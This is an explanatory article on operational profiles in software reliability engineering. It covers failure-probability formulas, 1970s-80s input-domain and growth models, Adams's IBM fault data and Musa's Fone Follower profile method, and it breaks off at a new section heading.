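# Operational profiles: why software reliability figures depend on how the software is used

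## Why a program's failure rate depends on how it is used

An operational profile is the set of demands that a system receives in use, each with its probability. A demand is one complete request to the system, such as a phone call to route, an image to classify or a task for a language model. Practitioners of software reliability engineering, which measures and predicts how often programs fail, hold that a program has a separate failure rate for each profile, so two people who run identical code can see very different failure rates. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. A common example is that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

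The standard definition of software reliability is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. That environment includes how the software is used, which an operational profile describes in numbers. Lyu, in the *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* (1996), takes the definition from the American National Standards Institute, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the same one.

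### Why a fixed program has a failure probability

Hardware parts wear out and break unpredictably, so it seems natural to give them a probability of failure. Software does not wear out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call it "pure design" and trace all its failures to design mistakes. A program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time until someone repairs it, and a program with no mistakes will never fail. People new to the subject therefore ask what there is to be uncertain about.

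Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows exactly which inputs a program will receive, or which of the inputs not yet run would make it fail (anyone who knew the second could repair the program). In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) uses statistical terms for these two kinds of uncertainty. The first is aleatory, meaning that it lies in the course of events, and the second is epistemic, meaning that it is a gap in the assessor's knowledge. Testing can narrow that gap, but it cannot establish what users will ask for next year.

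A program always treats the same input in the same way only if "input" is defined broadly. Many real programs appear to fail at random. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, count anything that affects the result as part of the input, including what earlier programs left in memory and how many other jobs are waiting for the processor. A long queue can make a correct answer arrive too late. For a control program that reads its sensors many times a second, one input may be a sequence of hundreds of readings.

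### Faults, failures and failure regions

A failure occurs when the running system does not do what is required. A fault is a defect in the program that can cause a failure. A fault can stay in the code for years without causing a failure if no input reaches it. A fault's failure region is the set of inputs on which it causes a failure, and all of a program's failure regions together make up its failure set.

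"Fault" is the least well defined of these terms, and Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, would prefer testers to drop it. Programmers usually identify a fault by the change that fixed it, but many different changes could have fixed the same failure, each removing a somewhat different set of failing inputs. A tester who needs five repairs to remove a set of failing inputs will seem to have found more faults than a colleague who removes the same failing inputs with one. Frankl and colleagues therefore define a failure region as a set of failing inputs that some change to the program eliminates exactly. Littlewood and Strigini define the size of a fault as the probability that a demand from the operational profile lands in its failure region, so the same fault can be large for one group of users and negligible for another.

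Measuring a failure rate also requires what engineers call an oracle, which is the person, second program or table of correct answers used to decide whether an output counts as a failure. Theoretical work often assumes a perfect oracle, as Frankl and colleagues do. Real oracles raise false alarms and let wrong outputs pass, so a measured failure rate reflects the oracle's mistakes as well as the program's. When the requirement is partly a matter of taste, such as the tone of an email in Zhao's example, two users may send a language model the same demand, receive the same text and disagree about whether it failed.

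### The formula, and two users of one program

Frankl and colleagues combine these pieces in one short formula. Let Q(x) be the probability, under the profile, that the next demand is the input x. Let φ(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. The probability of failure on demand, p, is then

p = Σ Q(x) φ(x), summed over all inputs x.

Since φ(x) is zero wherever the program succeeds, p is the sum of the profile's probabilities over the failure set. The program and its specification determine φ, and the users determine Q. A program with a very large failure set still has p = 0 for someone whose demands never fall inside it, while a program that fails on a single input has p = 0.5 for someone who sends that input every other time.

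Nobody can write down Q input by input for a program of any size, and Frankl and colleagues concede that even a crude approximation takes considerable effort. Engineers therefore work with a partition, a division of all inputs into classes, each with its own share of use and its own failure probability. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with groups of language models working together, defines the profile in this way, as a list of the probabilities that a demand falls in each class. In the method of John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the classes are operations. An operation is a major task that the system performs for whoever started it, after which control returns to the system. The examples in StickyMinds' *more reliable software faster and cheaper* include entering a phone number and processing a fax call. If class k has share wₖ of all demands and failure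 probability θₖ, the formula becomes

p = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ.

Suppose a program has two operations. Operation A fails once in 10,000 runs and operation B once in 100. If one user runs A 99% of the time and B the rest, the probability that a run fails is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199, or about 0.02%. If another user runs each operation half the time, the probability is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00505, or about 0.5%. The program fails about 25 times as often for the second user, even though both run the same code.

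| | Mostly A | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A / share of B | 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% |
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.0199% | 0.505% |
| Average demands per failure | about 5,000 | about 200 |
| Chance of 1,000 demands without failure | 82% | 0.6% |

The profile also affects what is worth repairing. If the developers fixed every fault in B, the even-split user would have 99% fewer failures. The user who mostly runs A would have only about half as many as before, because the rare runs of B and the frequent runs of A cause almost equal numbers of that user's failures.

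The example assumes that B fails once in 100 runs for both users. But that figure is an average over some mix of inputs to B, and it may not hold if the second user gives B longer or more unusual files. *More Agents, More Reliable?* therefore calls for classes whose members are equally difficult. Whether a failure figure for one user applies to another depends largely on how closely the classes used in practice meet that condition.

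Researchers also disagree about whether every system has a usable profile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that there is none for AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks with tools. Agents may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, so there is no fixed distribution of demands to average over. Zhao argues instead that, for language models, the modelling becomes much harder but reliability keeps its meaning.

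### Failures per demand, per hour and over many demands

Probability of failure on demand suits systems that act only when something calls on them. Littlewood gives the requirement for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency as no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. Aircraft flight control runs continuously, so its requirement is a rate, such as 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. Engineers call the number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour or a million calls, the failure intensity.

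The figures in the two requirements differ by a factor of a million, but they are in different units, and converting one to the other requires knowing how often the system is used. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, one failure in 1,000 demands would be about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Similarly, at 100 demands an hour, the user who mostly runs A would see a failure about every 50 hours, and the user with an even split would see one about every two hours.

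The failure rate also depends on how time is measured. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, count the hours the processor spends running the program, because a program can fail only while it is running. If neither the program nor its profile changes, they treat failures as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate λ. The expected number of failures in τ hours is then λτ, and the probability of no failures is e^(−λτ). One possible goal they mention is a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 processor hours without failure, which means a failure intensity λ of at most about five per million hours.

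For separate demands, the probability of N in a row without failure is

R(N) = (1 − p)^N.

The last row of the table comes from this formula with N = 1,000. The formula holds only if p is the same for every demand and the outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing whether one demand succeeded doesn't help predict whether the next will. Emergency shutdowns months apart may come close to being independent, but successive sensor readings do not, because each is nearly the same as the last.

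Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, shows how wrong the formula can then be. The experiments used known faults in two versions of a reactor shutdown program. When Bishop drew every input afresh at random, the lengths of the failure-free runs fitted a constant failure probability. Bishop then changed the inputs by a small random step each time, as a slowly changing reactor might. The average failure probability per cycle stayed about the same, but the chance of failure fell rapidly as a failure-free run grew longer, then levelled off well below the average. This happened because all 30 defects that Bishop examined occupied connected patches of the input space. Inputs that had just left a patch were still close to it and likely to re-enter it, while inputs that had moved far away could go a long time without causing a failure.

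A long failure-free run on similar inputs is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests. Zhao gives the example of 2,000 test results, which can carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones if they share users or circumstances. Littlewood and Strigini suggest counting a whole flight, or a long stretch of one, as a single demand. Successive demands may then be close to independent, even though the readings within each are not. This makes each test much longer, so the tester can run fewer of them.

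### Operational testing and debug testing

In operational testing, the tester draws demands at random with the probabilities they would have in use. The share that fails is an estimate of p, the probability that the program fails on a demand in use. In debug testing, the tester tries to find and remove faults by picking inputs that seem likely to cause failures, such as extreme values or rarely used features, even if those inputs seldom occur in use.

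Frankl and colleagues compare debug testing with operational testing by the failure probability that remains after testing and repair. In their simplest case, the program has a single failure region, which a demand in use hits with probability q and a debug test hits with probability d. Any hit during testing leads to a perfect repair. After T tests, the expected failure probability is q(1 − d)^T with debug testing and q(1 − q)^T with operational testing, so it is lower with debug testing whenever d is greater than q. For example, if users hit the region once in 10,000 demands and a shrewd tester hits it once in 100 tests, the fault has a 13% chance of surviving 200 debug tests, compared with 98% for 200 operational tests.

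When a program has several failure regions, operational testing can improve reliability more than debug testing, because debug testers may become very good at finding faults that few users meet. In E. N. Adams's data on IBM products, which both Littlewood and Zhao cite, roughly a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those would help users less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. Frankl and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. They see debug testing as the only realistic way to improve very reliable programs further, since operational tests would almost never fail. But debug testing cannot show how reliable the program has become.

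The failure rate in a debug test has no necessary relation to the failure rate in use, but testers can sometimes correct for the difference. Suppose a tester runs operations A and B 1,000 times each and sees about ten failures, nearly all in B. The raw rate of 0.5% is right for the user who runs A and B equally often, but 25 times too high for the user who mostly runs A. Weighting each operation's failure rate by its share of a user's runs gives an estimate for either user. Zhao describes the general form of this correction, importance sampling, in which testers run failure-prone cases more often than users do and then reweight the outcomes to match the profile.

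Both the correction and ordinary operational testing rely on knowing the profile. The profile error is the difference between the profile assumed in testing and the one in actual use. Its effect is not necessarily proportional to its size. Bishop notes that if the usual inputs lie close to a failure region, a small shift in use could expose the program to much more of that region and greatly change the failure rate.

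### Reliability, safety and security

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A program that often misspells names is unreliable but not dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini treat the probability of a dangerous failure as a reliability figure for one class of failures, so the formulas above still apply if the oracle counts only failures of that class. Deciding which failures are dangerous requires a separate study of what the software controls.

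Avižienis and colleagues define security as a combination of confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure of information), integrity (no unauthorised alteration) and availability (service that is ready for authorised users). The operational profile is much less help in assessing security, because an attacker who finds one failing input can send it a thousand times a day, however rare it is in ordinary use. A value of p estimated from ordinary use therefore puts no bound on how often the system will fail under attack.

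## Counting failures by kind of input in the 1970s and 1980s

Testers can run only a small share of the inputs a program might receive. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) gives the example of the fire control software for the US Navy's Trident missile, where nobody could check every path through the code with every combination of inputs. In the 1970s several groups of engineers began to treat the tests they could run as a sample and estimate from it how often the program would fail in use. Engineers call these methods input-domain models.

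### Sampling runs from the profile

Eldred Nelson's version, the simplest, describes a program as a rule that gives an output for every input. The programmers intended one rule and wrote a slightly different one, and the program fails on any input where the two outputs differ by more than an agreed tolerance. Weighting each input by its probability in use gives the sum Σ Q(x) φ(x) again.

A tester can estimate that sum by operational testing. If f of n runs with inputs drawn from the profile fail, the estimate is

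p̂ = f / n.

Nelson suggested drawing the inputs by dividing the range of each input variable into subranges and giving each subrange a probability. Farr's example is a program that takes the distance to a target. If planners expect about a quarter of the distances to be above 3,500 nautical miles, about a quarter of the tests should use distances above 3,500. Farr considers the need to set these probabilities the method's biggest drawback. If testers set them for one variable at a time, the tests also won't reflect any connection between variables, such as long distances occurring mostly with one kind of target.

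The estimate is also crude when failures are rare. If the true probability is one in 1,000, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no failures and so estimating p as zero.

Elliott and colleagues, whose work Farr summarises, used the same kind of count to decide whether to release a program. After each test, the tester accepts the program, rejects it or runs another test. In Farr's example, the tester wants about a 5% chance of accepting a program that succeeds on only 70% of runs, and about a 10% chance of rejecting one that succeeds on 95%. The resulting rule is to accept a program that passes its first ten tests and reject one that fails twice in the first six. Elliott and colleagues define reliability as the share of all possible inputs on which the program succeeds, so the decision applies to a particular user only if the test inputs follow that user's profile.

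Nelson also allowed for tests whose inputs depend on their place in a sequence, as when a tester raises one variable step by step. Run j then has its own failure probability Pⱼ, and the chance of n runs without failure is (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ). But multiplying the terms still treats the runs as independent, so it would miss the effect that Bishop later found with slowly changing inputs.

### Weighting each class by its share of use

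Testers often choose inputs that put a program under stress, which makes f/n too high. Brown and Lipow's remedy was to test each class of inputs separately and weight the results by use. If class k has a share wₖ of use, and the tester sees fₖ failures in nₖ tests, the estimate is

p̂ = w₁f₁/n₁ + w₂f₂/n₂ + … + wₖfₖ/nₖ.

Suppose class A inputs make up 99% of use and class B inputs 1%. A tester runs 500 tests in each class and sees no failures in A and 50 in B. The raw failure rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Weighting each class's failure rate by its share of use gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is a fiftieth of the raw rate.

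Farr gives the variance of this estimate, which measures how much it would vary if the tester repeated the whole exercise. Provided that the inputs within each class follow the profile, it is

Var(p̂) = Σ wₖ² θₖ(1 − θₖ) / nₖ,

where θₖ is the true failure probability in class k. The tester doesn't know θₖ and has to use the observed fraction fₖ/nₖ instead. In the example, class B contributes 0.01² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 500, and the square root of that gives a standard error of about 0.013 percentage points. If the tester had drawn all 1,000 inputs from the profile, only about ten would have come from B, with about one failure among them, and the standard error would have been about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself.

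The smaller figure understates the uncertainty, though, most of which comes from class A. Class A adds nothing to the calculated variance because the tester saw no failures there, but 500 successes are compatible (at the usual 95% confidence) with a failure probability in A of up to about 0.6%. Since A makes up nearly all of the use, the true p could be about seven times the estimate.

The variance formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of tests, which is to make nₖ proportional to wₖ√(θₖ(1 − θₖ)). A class should therefore get more tests if people use it heavily or if its outcomes are hard to predict. If A's true failure rate is one in 10,000 runs and B's is one in ten, about 770 of the 1,000 tests should go to A. A tester who used A's observed failure rate of zero would give it none. To apply the rule, the tester needs a reasonable guess, before testing starts, at the same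 failure probabilities the tests are meant to measure.

Farr has two objections to Brown and Lipow's method. First, people assign the shares of use by judgement, and their mistakes carry through to the result. In the example, the estimate doubles if B really accounts for 2% of use. Second, the method requires homogeneous classes, in which every input is equally likely to cause a failure, and Farr thinks it impossible to establish that any class meets this requirement. Nelson suggested grouping inputs by the logic path they take through the code. This gives testers a definite rule for forming classes, but inputs on the same path can still behave differently. For example, a path that divides two numbers works for most inputs but fails when the second is zero.

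Sugiura, Yamamoto and Shiino instead divided inputs into those that a given user sends and all the others, which nobody tests. Farr calls their model very simplistic and notes that nobody had applied it to data. Still, it shows what a weight of zero means. Tests of the inputs a user sends provide no direct evidence about the others, so a user whose needs change may start sending inputs for which there is no estimate.

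### Where the failing inputs lie

Whether any class can be homogeneous depends on how failing inputs are arranged. In 1988, Paul Ammann and John Knight studied this using programs from an earlier experiment, for which students had independently written 27 versions of one program. The program reads a set of radar points and determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. For example, it checks how far apart consecutive points are and whether three consecutive points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Nancy Leveson had run each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

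Ammann and Knight plotted two-dimensional slices through the failure regions of known faults in these versions, varying two input values and holding the rest fixed. The failing inputs formed solid patches with definite edges, much as in the reactor shutdown programs that Bishop studied five years later. Ammann and Knight also moved the radar points slightly after a failure and ran the program again. The second run avoided some faults much more often than others, as one would expect if some patches are much larger than others.

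Patches make it hard to define homogeneous classes. If failing inputs were scattered evenly through a class, every user of that class would see the same failure rate. With a patch, one user's inputs may fall mostly inside it and another's entirely outside, so the class's average failure rate is wrong for both. Narrower subranges may not help much. A fault in the circle check, for example, could depend on the relative positions of three points, wherever they are on the map. Its failure region would then cut across any classes defined by the coordinates of single points.

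### Use as movement between modules

Roger Cheung's user-oriented model of 1980 divides the program instead of its inputs. The units are modules, the separately written parts of the program, and the profile enters through the probabilities with which control passes from one module to the next. A user who often asks for a calculation sends control to the calculating module often. (The usage models of Cleanroom testing also have states and transition probabilities, but there the states are stages in a person's use of the program.)

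Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram set out the calculation in *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty* (2004). Module i works correctly with probability Rᵢ, and control then passes to module j with probability pᵢⱼ. A run ends in one of two further states, C for correct output or F for failure. From module i, a run moves to module j with probability Rᵢpᵢⱼ and to F with probability 1 − Rᵢ. If the last module, n, works correctly, the run ends in C. The reliability of the program is the probability that a run starting in module 1 ends in C.

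A run may pass through the same module many times, so the calculation has to add up routes of every length. Let M be the matrix of the products Rᵢpᵢⱼ. The entries of Mᵏ are the probabilities of getting from one module to another in exactly k steps without failure, and the sum I + M + M² + … equals (I − M)⁻¹. If s₁ₙ is the entry of that matrix in row 1 and column n, the program's reliability is

R = s₁ₙRₙ.

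For example, a program might have three modules. Module 1 reads a command. With probability a, it passes control to module 2, which does a calculation and returns to module 1. Otherwise it passes control to module 3, which prints the result and stops. If modules 1 and 3 never fail and module 2 fails once in 100 calls, the formula reduces to R = (1 − a)/(1 − 0.99a). For a user with a = 0.1, about 0.11% of runs fail. For a user with a = 0.9, who makes nine calculations in an average run, about 8.3% fail, which is about 74 times the first user's rate.

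The model has a new form of the homogeneity problem, because Rᵢ is a single number for each module, whatever data the module receives and whichever module called it. Cheung also assumed that the next module to run depends only on the current one, so the model can't represent, for example, a user who always prints after the third calculation.

Cheung used the model to calculate how much the program's reliability would change with each module's, so that developers could see which module most deserved their effort. According to Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram, that analysis treated the transition probabilities as fixed and known. In the example, improving module 2 matters far more for the second user than for the first, so a wrong value for a could lead developers to work on the wrong module.

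### Predicting failures from the time between them

Some engineers sorted failures by input, while others recorded only when failures happened. Farr explains that time can be a useful measure even for software because a program in use receives such varied inputs that its failures seem to occur at random over time. The link between time and failure therefore depends on the operational profile.

Musa's execution-time model of 1975 measures time in hours of processor use. It is a reliability growth model, which means that it predicts future failures from past ones while programmers repair the faults. In its basic form, the program starts with ν₀ faults and a failure intensity of λ₀ failures per hour. Programmers remove one fault after each failure, and every fault contributes equally to the intensity. After μ failures the intensity is therefore λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀). Since failures arrive more slowly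 as fewer faults remain, the expected intensity after τ hours of testing is

λ(τ) = λ₀ e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀).

If a program starts with 50 faults and an intensity of one failure per hour, 100 hours of testing would reduce the intensity to e⁻², or about 0.14 failures per hour, and uncover about 43 of the faults.

This formula has no symbol for how people use the program. The profile is implicit in λ₀, because the rate at which a fault causes failures depends on how often inputs reach it. Suppose the 50 faults are all in operation A, and operation B has another 50 just like them. Testers who run only A for 100 hours will see failures that fit the formula perfectly, and will predict 0.14 failures per hour. But a customer who spends half the time in B will have 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.57 failures per hour, which is four times the prediction. The testers could not have discovered this from the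 record of failure times. Farr lists, among the assumptions of Shooman's early growth model, that testers operate the software much as its users will, but this is easy to forget once the curve fits.

In *Software Reliability Modeling*, a survey from about 1979, Musa wrote that the quality of an estimate depends on how representative the testing is. Testing usually differs from use, so the survey describes a "test compression factor", which converts hours of testing into the equivalent hours of operation. In a printout from one project, the most likely value for the mean time to failure had risen from 0.8 hours to 20.4 hours after 136 failures in about 25 hours of testing, against a goal of 27.8 hours. These absolute figures depend on the compression factor, which in practice engineers could only estimate from a similar project in a similar test environment. Musa considered the relative figures,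 which show progress, highly accurate.

But a single factor can correct only for a difference in pace. If testers run every operation ten times as often as users do, dividing by ten corrects the figures, but if they neglect B, the faults in A and B need different corrections. Even the relative figures are valid only while the mix of tests stays the same, since testers who moved from A to B halfway through would see the failure intensity jump even though the program had not become worse.

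In the survey, Musa also called the input-domain models theoretically appealing but impractical, because any useful program has too many possible inputs to enumerate, and each would need weighting by its frequency and running time. This is a fair objection to listing every input, but it applies less to Nelson's estimator, which needs only a way of drawing inputs, or to Brown and Lipow's, which needs a manageable number of classes. By 1979, engineers had applied the execution-time model to more than 20 software systems, and users could run it on failure times that projects were already collecting. That convenience probably contributed more to the adoption of the growth models than any theoretical advantage did.

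The assumption that all faults contribute equally was harder to defend. In 1984 Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto published a model in which each repair reduces the failure intensity by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount, so early repairs help much more than late ones. One would expect this if users run some operations far more often than others, because testing that resembles use will find the faults in the busiest operations first.

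### How unequal faults are

The IBM data that Adams published in the same year are the best-known evidence on this point. Adams examined failure reports from several years' use of nine widely used IBM products, including the MVS operating system and the COBOL compiler, and traced each failure to its cause. IBM sent customers fixes for faults that other customers had met, and Adams wanted to know whether installing them in advance was worthwhile.

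*Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces the data, with the faults sorted into eight classes by how long an average user would take to encounter one. The last column shows the share of a typical user's failures that comes from each class.

| Average years of use before a given fault causes a failure | Share of all faults fixed | Share of a typical user's failures |
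|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A fault in the last class causes failures about 3,000 times as often as one in the first. The two classes whose faults cause failures least often account for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures, while the two whose faults cause them most often account for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. If all faults contributed equally, as in Musa's basic model, removing 1.4% of them would prevent 1.4% of the failures. The pattern hardly varies between the nine products, and the share of faults in the 5,000-year class is between 31.2% and 34.3% for each.

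A thousand installations together accumulate 5,000 years of use in five years, so some customer is likely to meet even a very rare fault, though no single machine was watched for that long. Adams treated failures as random events in execution time and used the combined reports from all customers to estimate how failure rates varied among faults. These rates are estimates from a model, and the lowest are the least certain because each of those faults can have caused only a handful of reports.

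Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from removing a small number of high-rate faults, which customers find early in a product's life. Most faults found after some hundreds of months of combined use are so rare that a typical customer is better off installing a fix only if the problem appears. Every fix takes effort to install and may introduce a new fault. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts at repair.

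Cobb and Mills use the table to argue for operational testing, which tests software according to how it is used. They calculate that fixing the next fault found this way will raise the mean time to failure about 21 times as much as fixing the next fault found by coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through the code. The figure depends on their assumption that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. It also comes from faults left after IBM's own testing, and the mix in an untested program could be quite different. Cobb and Mills were both promoting a development method that relies on operational testing.

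Little other data exists to check the pattern against. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that most collections of fault reports don't record how much people used the software. Adams could relate failures to use because IBM charged customers for machine time and so kept a record of it. Jones calls the data set tiny, but one of the few of its kind that are public.

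The rates in the table are also averages over IBM's customers, each of whom had a different profile. A fault that an average customer would meet once in 5,000 years might turn up every month at a site that depends on an unusual feature. Adams's advice to wait also suits that site if it can tolerate the first failure, since it will meet the fault early and can then ask for the fix.

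## Musa's method for building an operational profile, 1987 to 1993

Brown and Lipow's estimate requires a list of input classes and each class's share of use, and Farr objected that testers had only their judgement to supply the shares. John Musa gave testers a procedure for finding them. He introduced the operational profile in a 1987 textbook with Anthony Iannino and Kazuhira Okumoto. Its original purpose, according to *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996), was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability figures from testing would reflect real use. By the time of *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993), the profile had also become a tool for deciding where developers should spend their time. The 1993 article divides the work of building a profile into five levels, starting with the people who buy the software and ending with tasks that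 a tester can run.

### From customers to operations

Suppose a company makes telephone exchanges for shops and hospitals. It wants to know how often people will use one particular operation, in which a switchboard attendant transfers a call to an outside number. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The customer profile lists the types of people or organisations that acquire the software. Planners group customers who are likely to use the product similarly, and take each group's share from sales records or market forecasts. Here, shops account for 70% of all use and hospitals for 30%. Tian (2005), in *Software Quality Engineering*, notes that planners can also weight customers by commercial importance. That may help a company decide what to build first, but the resulting figures are priorities rather than probabilities of use.

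The user profile lists the types of people who operate the software, who are often not its buyers. Attendants in shops and hospitals do the same work, so planners put them in one group. If shops account for 70% of all use and hospitals for 30%, and attendants account for 5% of use in shops and 15% in hospitals, then attendants' share of all use is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.08. Planners who estimate this share by counting people will get it wrong unless everyone uses the system equally often, because an attendant may handle more calls in an hour than an office worker makes in a week.

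The system-mode profile divides use into modes, which are sets of functions that belong together. Tian's examples are business use, personal use, attendant work, system administration and maintenance. If attendants work only in attendant mode and nobody else uses it, the mode's share is also 8%. Planners can also give functions for rare emergencies their own mode and profile, and test them much more than their share of use would justify.

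The functional profile lists the tasks that the requirements call for, usually before anyone has designed the program. Planners find these tasks in the requirements, in prototypes and in the manual for the previous release. If attendants account for 8% of all use and half of what they do is transfers, those transfers account for 4% of all use.

The operational profile replaces these functions with operations, the tasks that the finished program carries out. One function usually becomes several operations, because the program may need different code to transfer a call within the building and to an outside number. If a quarter of transfers go to outside numbers, the share of that operation is

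0.08 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1% of all use.

Each factor is a share of the level above it. Multiplying the factors is correct only if attendants in shops and hospitals divide their work in the same way. If they don't, planners have to follow each group down the levels separately and add the results. Even if the attendants do divide their work in the same way, the 1% is an overall figure, and the operation accounts for about 1.9% of use in a hospital and 0.6% in a shop. Tian advises building separate profiles for groups that differ fundamentally, and merging them only for an overall picture.

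Many projects can skip a level. In 1997 Chruscielski and Tian used the method on Cartridge Support Software, a Lockheed Martin program for air forces. Tian reports that the customers were so alike that one profile could serve them all, that the modes did not really differ, and that functions and operations were nearly the same. Most of the work went into a customer survey. Product managers, systems engineers and test engineers then checked the results.

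### Explicit and implicit profiles

Planners also have to decide how finely to divide the functions and operations. In Musa's method, they choose key input variables, the inputs whose values most affect what the program does, and divide each variable's values into a few levels. For a telephone call, one variable might be the kind of call, with the levels voice and fax.

An explicit profile lists every combination of levels with its probability. An implicit profile lists the probabilities for each variable separately, and planners multiply them to get the probability of a combination. With five variables of four levels each, an explicit profile has 4⁵ = 1,024 entries and an implicit one has 20.

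As with Nelson's subranges, the shorter list is accurate only if the variables are independent. When they depend on each other, planners can instead draw a tree in which each operation is a path and each branch has its own probability. The chance that a call goes abroad, for example, can then differ between the fax and voice branches. The tree is more accurate, but if every branch differs, it needs as many figures as the explicit list.

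It helps to choose few variables, because each extra variable with four levels makes the explicit list four times as long. But every variable planners leave out can make the operations less homogeneous.

### The shorter method

Musa later taught a simpler procedure that produces one profile instead of five. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams and Musa, 2014), a tutorial by Laurie Williams from Musa's course, describes its five steps: identify who or what starts operations, list the operations, review the list, find how often each operation occurs, and turn those rates into probabilities.

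The slide *How is an Operational Profile Developed?*, from a 1999 version of the course, lists three kinds of initiator: users, external systems and the system itself. Customer types now serve only to identify the types of user. The change suits software that mostly responds to other machines, because a survey of its human users would miss most of the demands on it.

For each initiator, planners list operations, including housekeeping such as backups, from the requirements, manuals, earlier releases and conversations with expected users. As a rough guide, Williams and Musa suggest that each operation should differ from every other by at least 100 lines of code, so that testing it is likely to reveal faults that other tests would miss. At least one expert on each initiator then checks that the list is complete and short enough for the budget, and that each operation is a whole task. Displaying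 data, for example, is normally only part of an operation. Briand (2010), in *Introduction to Software Reliability Estimation*, adds that operations should be short enough for the system to run hundreds or thousands of them an hour.

The occurrence rates can come from system logs, field data on a similar product or the business case for the new one. In a StickyMinds article, Musa says that engineers often don't know how much of this data their company has, because the business side holds it. If there is no data, Williams and Musa suggest the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing a summary of the group's answers. Planners can also group the rare operations and give each the same probability. Tian ranks measurement as the most accurate and most expensive source, followed by customer surveys and then expert opinion. Musa thought that even a profile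 with errors was far better than none, a claim that researchers began to test in 1994.

Williams and Musa estimate that building a profile takes roughly half a staff hour per operation. Most products have between 20 and several hundred operations, so a profile would take ten hours for a product with 20 operations and 150 hours for one with 300. Tian gives an average of one staff month for a project on which ten developers work for 18 months, or about 0.6% of the effort. Tian estimates the benefit at about ten times the cost, and AT&T also reported savings.

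### The Fone Follower example

Musa's standard teaching example was Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service. Musa (1999) explains in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* that it comes from a real AT&T project, with the name and some details changed to protect company data. Subscribers call the service and enter the numbers where they plan to be at different times. The service forwards their voice and fax calls to those numbers. If nobody answers a voice call, it pages the subscriber. If that fails or the subscriber has no pager, it sends the call to voice mail.

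The table combines Musa's probabilities with the initiators and hourly rates that Briand gives for the same example.

| Operation | Initiator | Runs per hour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | Telephone network | 18,000 | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | Telephone network | 17,000 | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | Telephone network | 17,000 | 0.17 |
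| Fax call | Telephone network | 15,000 | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after page | Telephone network | 12,000 | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after page | Telephone network | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Phone number entry | Subscriber | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Audit of a section of the number database | Fone Follower | 900 | 0.009 |
| Add subscriber | System administrator | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Delete subscriber | System administrator | 50 | 0.0005 |
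| Recover from hardware failure | Fone Follower | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The system runs about 100,000 operations an hour, and an operation's probability is its hourly rate divided by that total. The telephone network starts 89% of the operations. Recovery from hardware failure is only one operation in a million, but at this volume it still happens about every ten hours.

Voice calls make up 74% of operations, with 39% going to subscribers with pagers and 35% to subscribers without. People answer the service's first ring in 44% of the calls to subscribers with pagers and 51% of the calls to subscribers without. An implicit profile with one list for pagers and another for answers would miss this difference. It would put answered calls to subscribers with pagers at 18.4% of operations instead of 17%, an error of about 8%.

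Musa also recommends using the profile to plan releases, putting the most-used operations in an early version and the rest in later ones. In Fone Follower, phone number entry and the six kinds of call account for 99% of use. But a release with only those seven operations would be useless, because nobody could add a subscriber. Planners still have to work out which operations depend on others, because shares of use do not show this.

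### Allotting test cases

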